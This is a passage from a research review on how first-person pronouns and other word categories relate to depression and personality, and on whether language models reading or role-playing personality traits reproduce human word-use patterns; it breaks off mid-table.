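The most common explanation is that distress turns people's attention inward, which makes them use "I" more. *Me, myself, and I* (Brockmeyer, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2015) reviews the theory behind it. In this theory, paying attention to yourself leads you to compare how you are with how you would like to be. If you fall short and see no way to close the gap, you feel bad and keep making the comparison. Some experiments support parts of this. Putting people in a sad mood made them more self-focused, while neutral and happy moods did not. Experimenters have also used the rate of "I" to check whether a mirror in front of participants had made them more self-aware.

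A narrower version of the same explanation is that only rumination, an unproductive kind of attention to the self, matters. To test it, Brockmeyer and colleagues distinguished brooding (passively dwelling on the gap between how things are and how one wants them to be) from reflection (deliberately trying to work out what is wrong). They asked 29 healthy people to talk about one of the saddest and one of the happiest moments of their lives. The rate of "I" in the sad memories correlated .47 with brooding and .11 with reflection. If any kind of self-focus were enough, reflection should have correlated about as strongly as brooding. With 29 people, however, the confidence intervals are very wide (roughly .12 to .71 for brooding and −.27 to .46 for reflection), and neither correlation was significant among the study's depressed patients.

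The most mundane explanation is **topic**. Neurotic people may talk about their own troubles more often, and sentences about one's own troubles, such as "I failed the exam and I can't sleep", tend to need "I". They would then say "I" more often even if they were no more self-focused than other people with the same troubles.

Topic has a large effect on pronouns. In *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features of Negative but Not Positive Autobiographical Narratives*, Tuck, Zhu and Thompson (2026) randomly assigned 457 students to write for three minutes about their saddest or happiest experience. To match the mood, the sad group heard the Adagio in G minor as they wrote and the happy group heard a Brandenburg Concerto. The students also filled in a depression questionnaire.

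| | Sad story | Happy story |
|---|---|---|
| First-person singular rate | 10.5% | 8.3% |
| Its correlation with depression | .15 | −.05 |
| Correlation between negative tone and depression | .17 | .03 |

In the first row, the assigned topic alone produces a *d* of about 0.6, three times the 0.2 that corresponds to a correlation of .10. A fairly small difference in how often people bring up sad events could therefore produce much of the association between "I" and neuroticism in ordinary speech.

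Sad stories may contain more "I" partly because happy ones have more people in them. In *My Sadness*, a study of 28 healthy people, the participants used more "I" in negative stories and tended to use more "we" in positive ones. (The evidence isn't unanimous. *Linguistic analysis of the autobiographical memories of individuals with major depressive disorder* found that healthy people said "I" more in positive memories, and depressed people in negative ones.)

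The second row of the table best fits rumination, in which people prone to distress turn to themselves when they think about something bad. Choice of topic can't explain the row, because everyone in the sad group had the same assignment and the more depressed students still used "I" more. General self-focus doesn't explain it either, because it should have raised the rate of "I" in the happy stories too. The pattern held after Tuck and colleagues controlled for how much the task had changed each student's mood, so the subject of the story seems to matter more than the mood it produced.

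I wouldn't treat this as settled. The difference between the two correlations was only modestly significant (*p* = .037). The students also chose their own sad events, so a depressed student may have picked a personal failure while another student picked a grandparent's funeral. A stricter test would have everyone write about the same event.

Studies of interviews give the topic explanation more support. *Linguistic Self-Focus, Depression, and Life Stress in Adolescents* (DeLap, Chang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed interviews in which 241 teenagers described stressful events in their lives. Those who said "I" more had been through more stress, brooded more and reported more depressive symptoms. Most of these associations were no longer significant after further checks, including controls for the amount of stress. Teenagers with more troubles to recount may just have needed "I" more often.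 But if neurotic teenagers get into more stressful situations, controlling for stress also removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

In counseling, everyone talks about their own troubles, so topic should matter less. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Expressions of Depression and Anxiety in Chinese Psycho-counseling*, studied 735 text-based sessions with 82 clients, who filled in depression and anxiety scales before each session. Clients with higher scores used more negative emotion words, but their use of "I" was unrelated to either scale. The topic explanation predicts this result, but it could also have arisen because Chinese speakers can leave out the subject of a sentence, or because the researchers had turned away applicants with more serious symptoms, which narrowed the range of scores.

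Rumination and topic are also hard to separate in principle. A person who keeps thinking about their troubles will keep bringing them up, so rumination may affect speech partly through the choice of topic. Both probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does.

### Why "I" cannot diagnose anyone

Suppose a company ranks 1,000 people by how often they say "I" and flags the top 100 as possibly depressed. If the correlation between saying "I" and depression is .13 and both scores are normally distributed, about 14 of those flagged would be among the 100 most depressed people. Choosing 100 people at random would find about 10. The company would miss about 86 of the most depressed people and needlessly worry as many others.

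The difference is also tiny within a single text. In the sad stories, a student one standard deviation above average in depression would use first-person singular pronouns about 0.6 percentage points more than an average student. The stories were about 120 words long, so this is less than one extra pronoun per story. Blue quotes Mehl's estimate that the average person speaks about 16,000 words a day, including about 1,400 first-person singular pronouns, and that people prone to distress may use up to 2,000. Because the correlations are so small, the figure of 2,000 must describe unusual cases rather than the typical anxious person.

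Combining "I" with other word categories doesn't obviously help detect depression. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) used five collections of English and Chinese recordings, mostly interviews and consultations, with 52 to 275 people each. They trained programs to tell depressed from non-depressed speakers using modern numerical summaries of the audio and, in some versions, of the transcript. Adding each speaker's full set of LIWC scores raised accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.002 in one main setup and lowered it by 0.008 in the other.

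The team also gave speakers someone else's LIWC scores to test whether the correct scores mattered. The correct scores did better by 0.008 in the first setup and worse by 0.001 in the second. When the team did the same swap with a numerical summary of the transcript's meaning, the correct summary did better by 0.082. Self-focus words showed no stable difference between depressed and non-depressed speakers across the five collections. Yeh and colleagues suggest that interviews constrain how people refer to themselves, unlike free writing or social media. Five collections are too few to rule out a small benefit from LIWC, but such a benefit would not be enough for a diagnosis.

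A screening tool based on "I" might also work for only some groups. Tuck and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rai and colleagues in which the use of "I" on social media was associated with depression in White people but not in Black people.

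## Do readers judge personality from the words that really reveal it?

The correlations so far connect words with writers' descriptions of themselves, but readers also form impressions of a writer's personality. In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, a word is a cue from which a reader infers a trait. The cue's validity is how strongly it correlates with the trait, and its utilization is how strongly it affects the reader's judgment.

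Readers rely on some invalid cues. When people guess whether a person or an AI wrote a text, they take first-person pronouns as a sign of a human author. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes this as a plausible rule that doesn't work.

For personality, the best evidence on utilization is the observer half of *The Kernel of Truth in Text-Based Personality Assessment*, which pools five studies of 1,637 people. The strongest correlation for each trait ranges from .18 to .39, compared with .08 to .14 for self-reports. Together, the word categories account for 38.5% of the variance in observers' ratings but only 5.1% in self-reports. (Without the correction for unreliable trait scores, the figures are 24.2% and 3.8%.)

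We should expect a large gap. A self-report draws on years of experience, most of which never gets into the text, while a stranger has little except the text to go on. The 38.5% therefore measures how heavily observers rely on words, not how accurately they judge personality.

### The 20 shared pairs

In 20 of the 260 possible pairs of a word category and a trait, the correlation is significant and at least .05 in both self-reports and observer ratings:

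- Neuroticism goes with more "I", more pronouns overall, more anxiety words, sadness words and negations, and fewer articles.
- Agreeableness goes with more positive emotion words and fewer negative emotion, anger and swear words.
- Conscientiousness goes with fewer negative emotion, anger, swear and body words.
- Extraversion goes with more positive emotion words, sexual words and words about friends.
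- Openness goes with longer texts, more long words and fewer words about time.

Some of these pairs overlap because LIWC's lists are nested. But readers probably get more than 20 right. About 65 pairs pass the same test in self-reports alone, but the observer studies are too small to confirm many of them. Social words, for example, correlate .08 with self-reported extraversion and .07 with observers' ratings of it. The pair isn't among the 20 because the confidence interval for observers includes zero (−.05 to .19).

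### Where readers and writers disagree

Observers sometimes treat a word as a sign of a trait when it doesn't indicate that trait, or even indicates the opposite one. The table gives corrected correlations with their 95% confidence intervals.

| Words and trait | Self-reports | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative words and conscientiousness | −.06 (−.09 to −.03) | .13 (.08 to .18) |
| Tentative words and openness | .01 (−.02 to .05) | .16 (.05 to .28) |
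| Long words and conscientiousness | .02 (−.01 to .06) | .20 (.01 to .39) |
| "I" and conscientiousness | −.03 (−.06 to .01) | −.21 (−.38 to −.04) |
| Negative emotion words and extraversion | −.03 (−.05 to −.01) | .12 (.01 to .23) |
| Swear words and openness | .02 (.00 to .04) | −.16 (−.30 to −.02) |
| Family words and agreeableness | .07 (.03 to .10) | −.05 (−.10 to −.01) |

Observers rate people who write "maybe" and "perhaps" as more conscientious, but those people rate themselves as slightly less conscientious. The observers may take hedging as a sign of careful thought. They also rate people who use long words and avoid "I" as more conscientious, so they seem to associate the trait with formal writing.

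Observers associate extraversion with emotional language of any kind, including positive emotion words (a correlation of .17), anger words (.17) and swear words (.19). Of these, only positive emotion words have more than a negligible positive correlation with self-reported extraversion.

Readers seem to link the best-known markers to the right traits but overestimate the strength of the link. Use of "I" correlates .10 with self-reported neuroticism and .29 with observers' ratings of it (interval .10 to .49). Negative emotion words correlate .12 with self-reported neuroticism and .26 with observers' ratings, but the interval for observers' ratings includes zero (−.09 to .60). Readers probably do treat these words as a sign of neuroticism, but the five studies don't establish it.

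Most of the observer estimates are similarly imprecise. The strongest, −.39 between swear words and agreeableness, has an interval from −.71 to −.07. A single study supplies 942 of the 1,637 people, and only one observer rated each of them. With so many intervals, some would exclude zero by chance. The interval for negative emotion words and extraversion barely excludes zero, so that result could easily be a fluke. The result for tentative words and conscientiousness is much more secure, because its two intervals are far apart and on opposite sides of zero.

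The disagreements could also mean that the observers are right and the self-reports are wrong. Self-reports depend on people's insight into themselves, as *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives* points out. Someone who swears at everybody may sincerely believe they are easy to get along with. Even the result for tentative words could arise this way, if people who hedge in their writing also hedge when rating their own diligence and circle 3 where others would circle 5. A third kind of evidence, such as ratings from friends or a record of missed deadlines, would help show whether the observers or the self-reports are more accurate.

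### How accurate a reader could be

In the large study with one observer per person, observers' ratings correlated with self-reports at .03 to .13. In Mehl's student recordings, which had six raters, the correlations ranged from .21 (openness) to .41 (extraversion). Averaging six people's ratings cancels out many of their individual quirks.

The lens model gives a rough limit on how much of this agreement can come from word counts:

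agreement from word counts = *G* × *R*(writer) × *R*(reader)

Here *R*(writer) is the correlation between self-reports and the best prediction of them from word counts, *R*(reader) is the same correlation for observers' ratings, and *G* is the correlation between the two predictions. The uncorrected variances of 3.8% and 24.2% give *R* values of .19 and .49. If readers weighted every category ideally, *G* would be 1 and the agreement would be .19 × .49, or about .10. A reader who used only ideally weighted word counts would reach an agreement of only .19.

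Mehl's raters did better than that for every trait, so they must have used something besides the categories, such as what the students talked about. Judges with richer material do better still. *Digital data and personality*, which pools 30 samples in which people judged others, found corrected correlations between these judgments and self-reports ranging from .38 for neuroticism to .57 for openness.

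### Language models as readers

Researchers can also use language models as observers, asking them to rate a writer's personality from a text, usually without examples of correct answers. *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models this way, using recordings of spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. The average of the models' scores matched self-reports best, with a correlation of about .42 for the spontaneous thoughts.

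The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, an article about the study, reports that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or family do. But it notes that the study didn't test this directly. The comparison uses typical figures from other research on different people.

Other studies found lower correlations. Marengo and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, combined inferences from several models and found correlations from .18 for neuroticism to .31 for openness. Harbison and Goel (2026), in *LEX-EC*, had GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, label the writers of 2,468 of the Pennebaker and King essays as high or low on each trait. The correlations ranged from .12 for neuroticism to .22 for conscientiousness. Using only high and low labels loses information, though. If both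 scores follow a bell curve and are split in the middle, a correlation of .34 shrinks to .22.

The amount of text matters at least as much as the model. Harbison and Goel also gave five models single Facebook statuses averaging 17 words, and only 4 of 50 correlations were significant.

Models do much better when researchers train them on texts paired with the writers' questionnaire scores. Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) used interviews with 518 people in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. GPT-5 mini gave weak and inconsistent results without such training. GPT-4.1 mini was trained on 80% of the interviews and reached .72 for conscientiousness and .63 for agreeableness on the other 20%.

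Those figures look too high for a questionnaire with only two items per trait, which gives noisy scores. The interviews also came from five groups, including firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis and first-year students, and the questions varied between groups. If the groups differed in average conscientiousness, a model could have scored well by learning to identify a speaker's group. Still, *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that untrained models matched self-reports worst and that the match improved with customization.

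An untrained model may miss the relevant cues, or it may detect them and draw the wrong conclusion. Laubrock's experiments show that the second can happen when models judge whether a person or an AI wrote a German text. Simple classifiers could tell the two apart from the internal states of six models, but the models' own answers often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Training one model on 2,000 correctly labeled news texts improved its answers about newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed them for chat messages. If the same is true of personality judgments, training could correct a model's use of cues in one kind of text but worsen it in another.

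### Which words the models use

*Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023) called for research on which features of language are associated with the scores that models assign. Harbison and Goel's masking experiment partly addresses this. They replaced most words about topics and personal background with underscores, leaving function words, emotion words and words about thinking. About 70% of each essay remained. They then asked GPT-5.4-mini to label the writers again.

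| Trait | Full essay | Masked essay |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | .17 | .16 |
| Conscientiousness | .22 | .12 |
| Extraversion | .19 | .15 |
| Agreeableness | .15 | .15 |
| Neuroticism | .12 | .08 |

The remaining words were enough to judge openness and agreeableness. For conscientiousness, the correlation fell by almost half, which suggests that the model had relied on topics. That would make sense, since conscientious people do write more about work (.08) and achievement (.07) in the pooled self-reports. Topics mattered even more in 226 posts in which graduate students introduced themselves to their class, where GPT-4o-mini's correlation for extraversion fell from .23 to .06.

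Sports or fitness was a doubtful cue in GPT-4o-mini's explanations of its extraversion labels. The model cited it 14 times when it correctly called a student extraverted and 14 times when it did so wrongly. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, and masked text is unlike anything people normally write.

Some models have learned cues unrelated to style. According to PsyPost's *AI’s personality-reading powers aren’t always what they seem, study finds*, models reasonably associated "sorority" and "fun" with extraversion in the student essays. But in a popular dataset labeled with Myers-Briggs types, a different personality system, they relied on people mentioning their own type.

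Telling a model what to look for doesn't reliably help either. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four small open models with a short prompt and a longer one that described each trait and listed typical signs of it. The longer prompt produced fewer unusable answers but made the models more likely to find the trait in any text.

None of this shows whether models share human readers' mistakes, which the University of Michigan article lists as an open question. The direct test would be to repeat the observer analysis with a current model as the observer and see whether it also rates people who write "perhaps" as more conscientious.

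### Acting out a trait

A model that plays a character has the reverse of a reader's task, because it starts from the trait and produces the words. The traits are unusually easy to recover from the text it writes. *Stories of Your Life as Others* (Wigler, Tsfasman and Matej Hrkalovic, 2026) started with 290 people's scores on the HEXACO, a questionnaire with six traits that resemble the Big Five. One model turned each person's scores into a character description of about 1,000 words, GPT-4.1 wrote a life story for the character, and a third model filled in the questionnaire from the story alone. The recovered scores correlated .75 with the originals, compared with .37 to .53 in the studies of human text that the paper reviews.

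They caution against comparing these figures directly, because the .75 measures how well a detailed description survives being turned into a story. Personality may also be easy to recognize in the stories because of the text that models learn from. That text seldom comes with the author's questionnaire scores, but it contains many characters whom a narrator calls anxious or outgoing, and whose dialogue a novelist wrote so that readers would recognize the type. A model asked to act out a trait may therefore reproduce what readers believe about the trait rather than how people with the trait write.

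Wigler and colleagues found some evidence against the strongest version of this hypothesis. They had models rate the stories and the same people's real conversations on ten features, such as warmth and humor, and the two sets of ratings correlated for nine of them. The character descriptions also included biographical facts from those conversations, which may have strengthened the correlations. However, warmth and humor are impressions of a text, and a story can match a person's conversations on both while using pronouns and hedges differently.

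Tentative words offer the clearest test. A model told to be conscientious should use more of them if it follows readers' beliefs about conscientious people, and slightly fewer if it follows how conscientious people actually write. The word "I" is a less useful test because readers associate it with neuroticism and neurotic people do use it more. For "I", the hypothesis predicts only that a model told to be neurotic will use the word more than neurotic people do.

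## Do models told to have a trait use the same kinds of words as people who have it?

The best-known direct comparison is *PersonaLLM*, in which Jiang and colleagues used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Their one-line prompts covered all 32 combinations of high and low traits. They created ten characters, or personas, for each combination, which gave 320 per model. After the questionnaire, they asked each persona for a personal story of 800 words and told it not to mention its traits explicitly. (The models often ignored the second instruction.)

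Every combination occurs equally often, so the assigned traits are uncorrelated. For instance, exactly half of the 160 neurotic personas are introverted. A marker of neuroticism in these stories therefore can't be a by-product of introversion in the prompt. If the prompt didn't specify introversion, the model could write neurotic personas as more introverted, and the marker could come from that instead.

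The researchers used LIWC-22 to count the words in each story by category, then correlated each category with each assigned trait, coded as high or low. They did the same with 2,467 of the student essays from Pennebaker and King's project. The main comparison covers 81 categories and five traits, which gives 405 correlations for each set of texts.

### How many categories match

The table shows how many categories correlated significantly with each trait in the essays, and how many of those also did so in the models' stories.

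| Trait | Essays | Also in GPT-3.5 | Also in GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 18 | 16 | 10 |
| Agreeableness | 23 | 16 | 13 |
| Conscientiousness | 31 | 1 | 11 |
| Neuroticism | 27 | 7 | 15 |
| Openness | 36 | 2 | 17 |
| Total | 135 | 42 (31%) | 66 (49%) |

Jiang and colleagues report these results as fractions, such as 10/18. The denominators are the same for both models, so each is presumably the number of categories that were significant in the human essays.

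GPT-4 matches more categories overall, but GPT-3.5 matches more on extraversion and agreeableness (32 of 41, against GPT-4's 23). On the other three traits, GPT-3.5 matches only 10 of 94. The questionnaire results suggest that when a prompt listed five traits, GPT-3.5 followed two of them and only partly followed the rest. Its answers separated extraverted from introverted personas with a Cohen's *d* of 7.81 and agreeable from antagonistic ones with a *d* of 5.93, but the values for the other three traits were between 1.56 and 2.90. GPT-4's values were all above 4.

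The number of matching categories depends heavily on sample size, so GPT-4's 49% doesn't mean that it gets half of human word use right. With 2,467 essays, a correlation of about .04 is significant, while 320 stories require about .11. If the human correlations were typically .07 and a model reproduced every one of them at exactly that size, each would have only a 24% chance of reaching significance in the stories. The model would then match about 32 categories, fewer than either real model. If the prompts described people so extreme that the correlations doubled to .14, the same model would match about 96.

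Some of the matches could also be due to chance. If assigning a trait to GPT-4 significantly changed a random half of all the categories, about 67 of the 135 would still match. We can't rule this out because the comparison doesn't report how many categories changed in GPT-4's stories but not in the essays. Some of the 135 are probably flukes too, since 405 tests would produce about 20 significant results even if personality had no effect on word use.

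The directions of the correlations are more encouraging, since they conflict in only one of the 27 example categories in the main table. Like students with the same traits, both models used more anxiety words when told to be neurotic, more curiosity words when told to be open, and fewer words about conflict when told to be agreeable. But the researchers picked these categories as representative examples, so the signs may agree better here than in the categories the table leaves out.

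### Two mismatches

The results conflict in direction only for sadness words. Neurotic writers used more of them in the essays, as did GPT-4's neurotic personas in their stories, but GPT-3.5's neurotic personas used fewer than its stable ones. This looks like a real failure by GPT-3.5 to match human usage, because the pooled human results also link sadness words to neuroticism.

**Achievement words** are a more doubtful case. Conscientious personas used more of them, but in the essays they had no significant relation to conscientiousness. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the models may be reflecting a stereotype, because conscientiousness is partly defined by striving for achievement. But in the pooled human data, conscientious people do use slightly more achievement words (a correlation of .07). Splitting the students into high and low scorers would reduce that correlation to about .06,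 which a study of 2,467 essays would fail to detect about one time in five. The writing task may also have hidden the link, because students writing down whatever crosses their minds have little reason to discuss their accomplishments. The models may therefore have reproduced a real link but got its size wrong.

### Different tasks and rough labels

Between 1997 and 2004, the students each spent 20 minutes writing down their stream of consciousness. The models wrote a story, which needs events, other people and usually an ending. The task can change a marker even among similar writers. For example, in the experiment by Tuck and colleagues, depression was associated with more use of "I" in sad stories but not in happy ones. Some of the differences between GPT-4 and the students could therefore come from the task. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn against treating the essays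 as an absolute standard. A fairer comparison would give people with known trait scores the same prompt for an 800-word story.

The high and low labels also mean different things in the two sets of texts. A student slightly above average in neuroticism gets the same label as one who is nearly always anxious, which weakens the human correlations by about a fifth. The personas are described only by their labels, so a persona is slightly neurotic only if the model happens to write it that way.

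### Pronouns, sentence length and questionnaire scores

The 81 categories in the main comparison are LIWC's psychological and topical ones. They leave out pronouns, long words and sentence length, which are among the features that interest psychologists most. An appendix to *PersonaLLM* covers some of these. GPT-4's neurotic personas used more "I" and less "we", its introverted personas also used more "I", and its open personas used longer words and sentences. Similarly, people high in neuroticism use more "I", and open people use more long words. But extraversion is almost unrelated to "I" in the pooled human data, so in making its introverted personas use more "I", GPT-4 seems to have changed a feature that has little to do with the trait in people.

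The appendix needs careful handling. Some of its signs contradict the accompanying text. For example, it describes neurotic GPT-4 personas as using more negative emotion words but prints the correlation as −.59. (The main table agrees with the description.)

It also correlates word use with the personas' questionnaire scores instead of their assigned traits. Scores on different traits can be correlated even though the assignments were not, and then one trait's markers show up under another. GPT-3.5 personas with higher conscientiousness scores used fewer anger words (−.43) and fewer conflict words (−.41), but only one of the 31 human markers of conscientiousness was significant for the assigned trait. Agreeableness had an even stronger correlation with conflict words (−.66), and low agreeableness probably produced much of the anger. A model that plays an antagonistic character may also describe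 that character as careless on the questionnaire.

The pattern is even cruder in Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Personas that scored as more agreeable, open or emotionally stable wrote happier stories with less about work. The use of work words correlated at .42 with neuroticism, −.48 with agreeableness and −.54 with openness. These results seem to reflect a single contrast between pleasant and unpleasant characters rather than three separate traits.

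### Can people recognize the assigned traits?

Jiang and colleagues also asked people to guess the personas' traits. They chose 32 of GPT-4's stories, one for each combination of traits, and excluded any that named a trait. Five people rated each story's writer on all five traits from 1 to 5. A second group of raters did the same after learning that an AI had written the stories.

Raters who did not know an AI had written the texts correctly identified extraversion or introversion 68% of the time, agreeableness 51% of the time, and the other traits close to 50% of the time. If neutral ratings of 3 counted as wrong, a person guessing evenly across the scale would be right only 40% of the time, so 50% may be slightly better than chance. Using the majority view of the five raters raised accuracy to 84% for extraversion and 69% for agreeableness.

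The correlations between the ratings and the personas' questionnaire scores use all five points of the scale:

| Trait | Raters not told about the AI | Raters told about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .64 | .42 |
| Agreeableness | .33 | .32 |
| Conscientiousness | .26 | .20 |
| Neuroticism | .23 | .17 |
| Openness | .22 | not significant |

These are high compared with results for human text. In the large study with one observer per person, observers' ratings correlated with self-reports at only .03 to .13. But a persona is either entirely high or entirely low on a trait, so its personality is easier to judge than a person's.

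Knowing that an AI wrote the stories seems to have made raters worse at judging extraversion in particular. They also found the stories less personal (3.99 out of 5, down from 4.32), so they may have stopped looking for a personality behind the text. I'm cautious about this because each rater judged eight stories, so each condition had about 20 raters. A few careless raters in one group could account for much of the difference.

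Extraversion may be easiest to recognize because it determines what happens in the story. *PersonaLLM* prints the openings of ten stories, chosen to illustrate the high and low ends of the five traits. Six contain the word "sanctuary" or "solitude", including those meant to illustrate antagonism, conscientiousness, neuroticism and emotional stability. A reader could identify the introverts from these settings without paying attention to pronouns. The neurotic narrator also sits alone, with cold coffee and an art book, but only three of the five raters recognized the neuroticism.

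Half of the personas were unconscientious and half were neurotic, so accurate ratings should average about 3 on each trait. The uninformed raters' averages were 3.86 for conscientiousness and 2.76 for neuroticism. GPT-4's stories seem to have struck them as responsible and fairly calm even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

### A predictor trained on human text

LIWC comparisons test one category at a time. Another approach is to train a program on human text to predict personality from all of a person's words together, then apply it to model text. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* did this with social media updates.

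The researchers described each character with trait adjectives, at nine levels from "extremely" low to "extremely" high. The description of a slightly introverted character included "a bit introverted, a bit unenergetic, a bit silent". They combined the 45 trait levels (nine for each of the five traits) with 50 short biographies containing details such as "I like to garden" to make 2,250 descriptions. Four models then wrote Facebook status updates as each character, covering topics such as work, family and romance. The researchers asked three of the models for 500 updates per description, or more than a million each.

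The predictor was Apply Magic Sauce, a research tool trained on people's status updates. The table gives the correlation between the level of the trait in the prompt and the level the tool detected in the model's updates.

| Trait | Flan-PaLM 540B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | .76 | .85 | .84 | .83 |
| Agreeableness | .77 | .79 | .84 | .89 |
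| Conscientiousness | .68 | .72 | .77 | .81 |
| Neuroticism | .72 | .77 | .77 | .74 |
| Openness | .47 | .76 | .84 | .82 |

Apart from Flan-PaLM's openness, every correlation is at least .68. This is good evidence that the words, taken together, changed in the direction the tool had learned from people. If a model had expressed neuroticism through words unrelated to human neuroticism, its correlation for that trait would have been near zero.

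But the result doesn't show which words changed. A predictor combines many weak signals into one score, so a few obvious words can change the score while everything else stays the same. When Flan-PaLM played extremely neurotic characters, its most frequent words included "hate", "depressed", "stressed" and "nervous". Enough of these would produce a high neuroticism score even if the model used "I" and "maybe" very differently from neurotic people. "Depressed" and "nervous" are also on the study's list of adjectives for high neuroticism, so the model may partly have repeated its instructions. One of the example updates for extremely low agreeableness mostly repeats "I hate people".

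High correlations don't mean that the models reproduced the human relationship at its proper strength either. Among people, the average correlation between questionnaire scores and personality predicted from text is .38. The prompts, however, covered a much wider range of personalities than a normal group of people does, which by itself raises the correlation. If trait scores are *k* times as spread out, a correlation *r* becomes

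*r*′ = *kr* / √(*k*²*r*² + 1 − *r*²)

A correlation of *r* = .38 rises to .63 if the spread doubles and to .78 if it triples. Much of the gap between people and models could therefore come from the extreme prompts.

These correlations also don't test selectivity, because they cover only the trait each prompt was meant to change. A prompt for high neuroticism might also have lowered the extraversion that the tool detected, and this table would not show it.

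### Newer models

A full repeat of *PersonaLLM* on the models of 2026 still seems to be missing, but several later studies cover parts of it.

Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, compared questionnaire answers with word use in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They mainly studied how to change a model's personality by editing its weights, but they also tested ordinary prompts that set all five traits. They interviewed Llama with questionnaire items, had a GPT model score the answers, and separately asked Llama to describe itself in 300 words. They combined the LIWC-22 results from the self-descriptions into one language score per trait.

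| Correlation of the prompted level with | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire score | .54 | .88 | .96 | .91 | .88 | .83 |
| LIWC language score | .25 | .27 | .54 | .21 | .17 | .29 |

The prompts changed the model's answers about itself on the questionnaire much more than they changed the kinds of words it used. A researcher who checked only the questionnaire would greatly overestimate the change in the model's language. Extraversion again showed most clearly, as it did with *PersonaLLM*'s human judges.

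But an average of .29 isn't low compared with the pooled human data, where an ideal combination of word categories correlates only about .19 with self-reports. The two figures come from different kinds of scores, so I wouldn't conclude much from the gap between them, but they suggest that the questionnaire results differ more from the human pattern than the word counts do.

Intermediate trait levels may be harder to convey than extremes. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) examined the vocabulary of texts written at different trait levels and found that most models conveyed fine gradations poorly. It recommends simple high and low labels instead. Nouns and adjectives reflected the traits better than verbs did, which fits the suspicion that models express personality largely through subject matter and description. The nine-level results for status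 updates look better, but a correlation across the whole range can be high even if a model does not reliably distinguish neighboring levels.

Han and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable result. They compared agents with high and low levels of each trait in several kinds of dialogue, and every difference they report matched the direction found in an earlier human meta-analysis. However, they tested only known human markers, so their study can't show whether the agents also differed in other kinds of words.

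Wigler and colleagues found weak correlations between generated life stories and the same people's real conversations, averaging .18 and reaching at most .27 (for vulnerability). Some weakness is unavoidable when comparing an 8,000-word life story with a three-minute chat during a cooperative task. Other models also did all the rating, and they may associate the same language with vulnerability as the model that wrote the stories.

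They also found that in GPT-4.1's stories, people who scored high on emotionality (roughly the HEXACO's counterpart to neuroticism) swung more between positive and negative chapters, with a correlation of .30. In the real conversations, the same people's tone varied more from one partner to the next (.17). The model had apparently reproduced their changes in mood as well as a general gloominess, and stories from three other models showed the same changes in mood.

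The traits were much easier to detect in the stories than in real speech. Personality scores recovered from GPT-4.1's stories correlated with the original questionnaires at .68 to .83, depending on the trait, compared with .05 to .42 for the real conversations.

Wigler and colleagues also found that newer models have a default personality that prompts must override. Without an assigned character, three leading models rated themselves about 5 for conscientiousness and about 1 for emotionality on a five-point scale. Their life stories scored 1.2 to 1.7 points higher for emotionality, but were still far from the human average. Human raters in *PersonaLLM* similarly found GPT-4's stories calm and responsible. This pattern suggests that a model must change more to play an anxious or careless character than a calm or diligent one.

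A better way to compare people and models is to analyze both in a single equation. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) does this for cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an intuitive but wrong answer. Its authors gave the same tests to people and to models playing people, and fitted an equation of this form for each LIWC category:

word rate = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × score + *b*₂ × source + *b*₃ × (score × source)

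If the source is coded 0 for people and 1 for models, *b*₁ is the change in word use per point of the test score among people, and *b*₃ is how much larger or smaller that change is in model text. A *b*₃ clearly different from zero means that the human association is stronger, weaker or reversed in model text. The equation also avoids the main problem with *PersonaLLM*'s count, in which a human marker can fail to match only because there were too few stories to detect it.

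The same equation would work for personality if Big Five scores replaced the test scores. A small study could find no clear difference only because its estimate of *b*₃ was imprecise, so it should report the confidence interval. It would also need people and models to answer the same writing request, and the student essays don't meet that requirement.

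## What happens to "I", negative emotion words, hedges and sentence length in model text?

Only one study reports all four of these markers for models with assigned traits. Han and colleagues gave a model one trait at a time, at a high or low level, and had it talk with a partner agent that had no assigned personality. The prompts described each trait with adjectives. High neuroticism was "anxious, moody, insecure" and so on, and low conscientiousness was "careless, disorganized, negligent, lazy, unreliable". The agents held four kinds of dialogue:

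- **Small talk.** The agent answered three casual questions, such as what it likes to do in its free time.
- **A refund dispute.** The agent played a buyer who wants a refund, and its partner played a seller who wants a bad review removed.
- **A museum fire.** The two agents started with opposite rankings of five artworks and tried to agree on which to save.
- **Comforting.** The partner confided something painful, such as failing a certification exam again, and the agent responded.

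The paper doesn't name the model that wrote the dialogues or give the number of dialogues. There were probably ten per condition, since all 20 agreement rates for the refund dispute and the museum fire are multiples of 10%. With 20 dialogues per condition, some rates would almost certainly have ended in 5.

The prompts did change behavior. Agreeable buyers had given up more than 40% of the refund by the end of the dispute, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. The table uses the paper's labels and shows how the four markers changed. Each cell gives the lowest and highest average across the four settings.

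| Marker and trait | Labeled "High" | Labeled "Low" |
|---|---|---|
| "I" (%), neuroticism | 5.1 to 5.2 | 8.6 to 9.2 |
| Negative emotion words (%), neuroticism | 2.5 in all four | 4.1 to 4.3 |
| Negative emotion words (%), conscientiousness | 2.9 to 3.0 | 3.6 to 3.9 |
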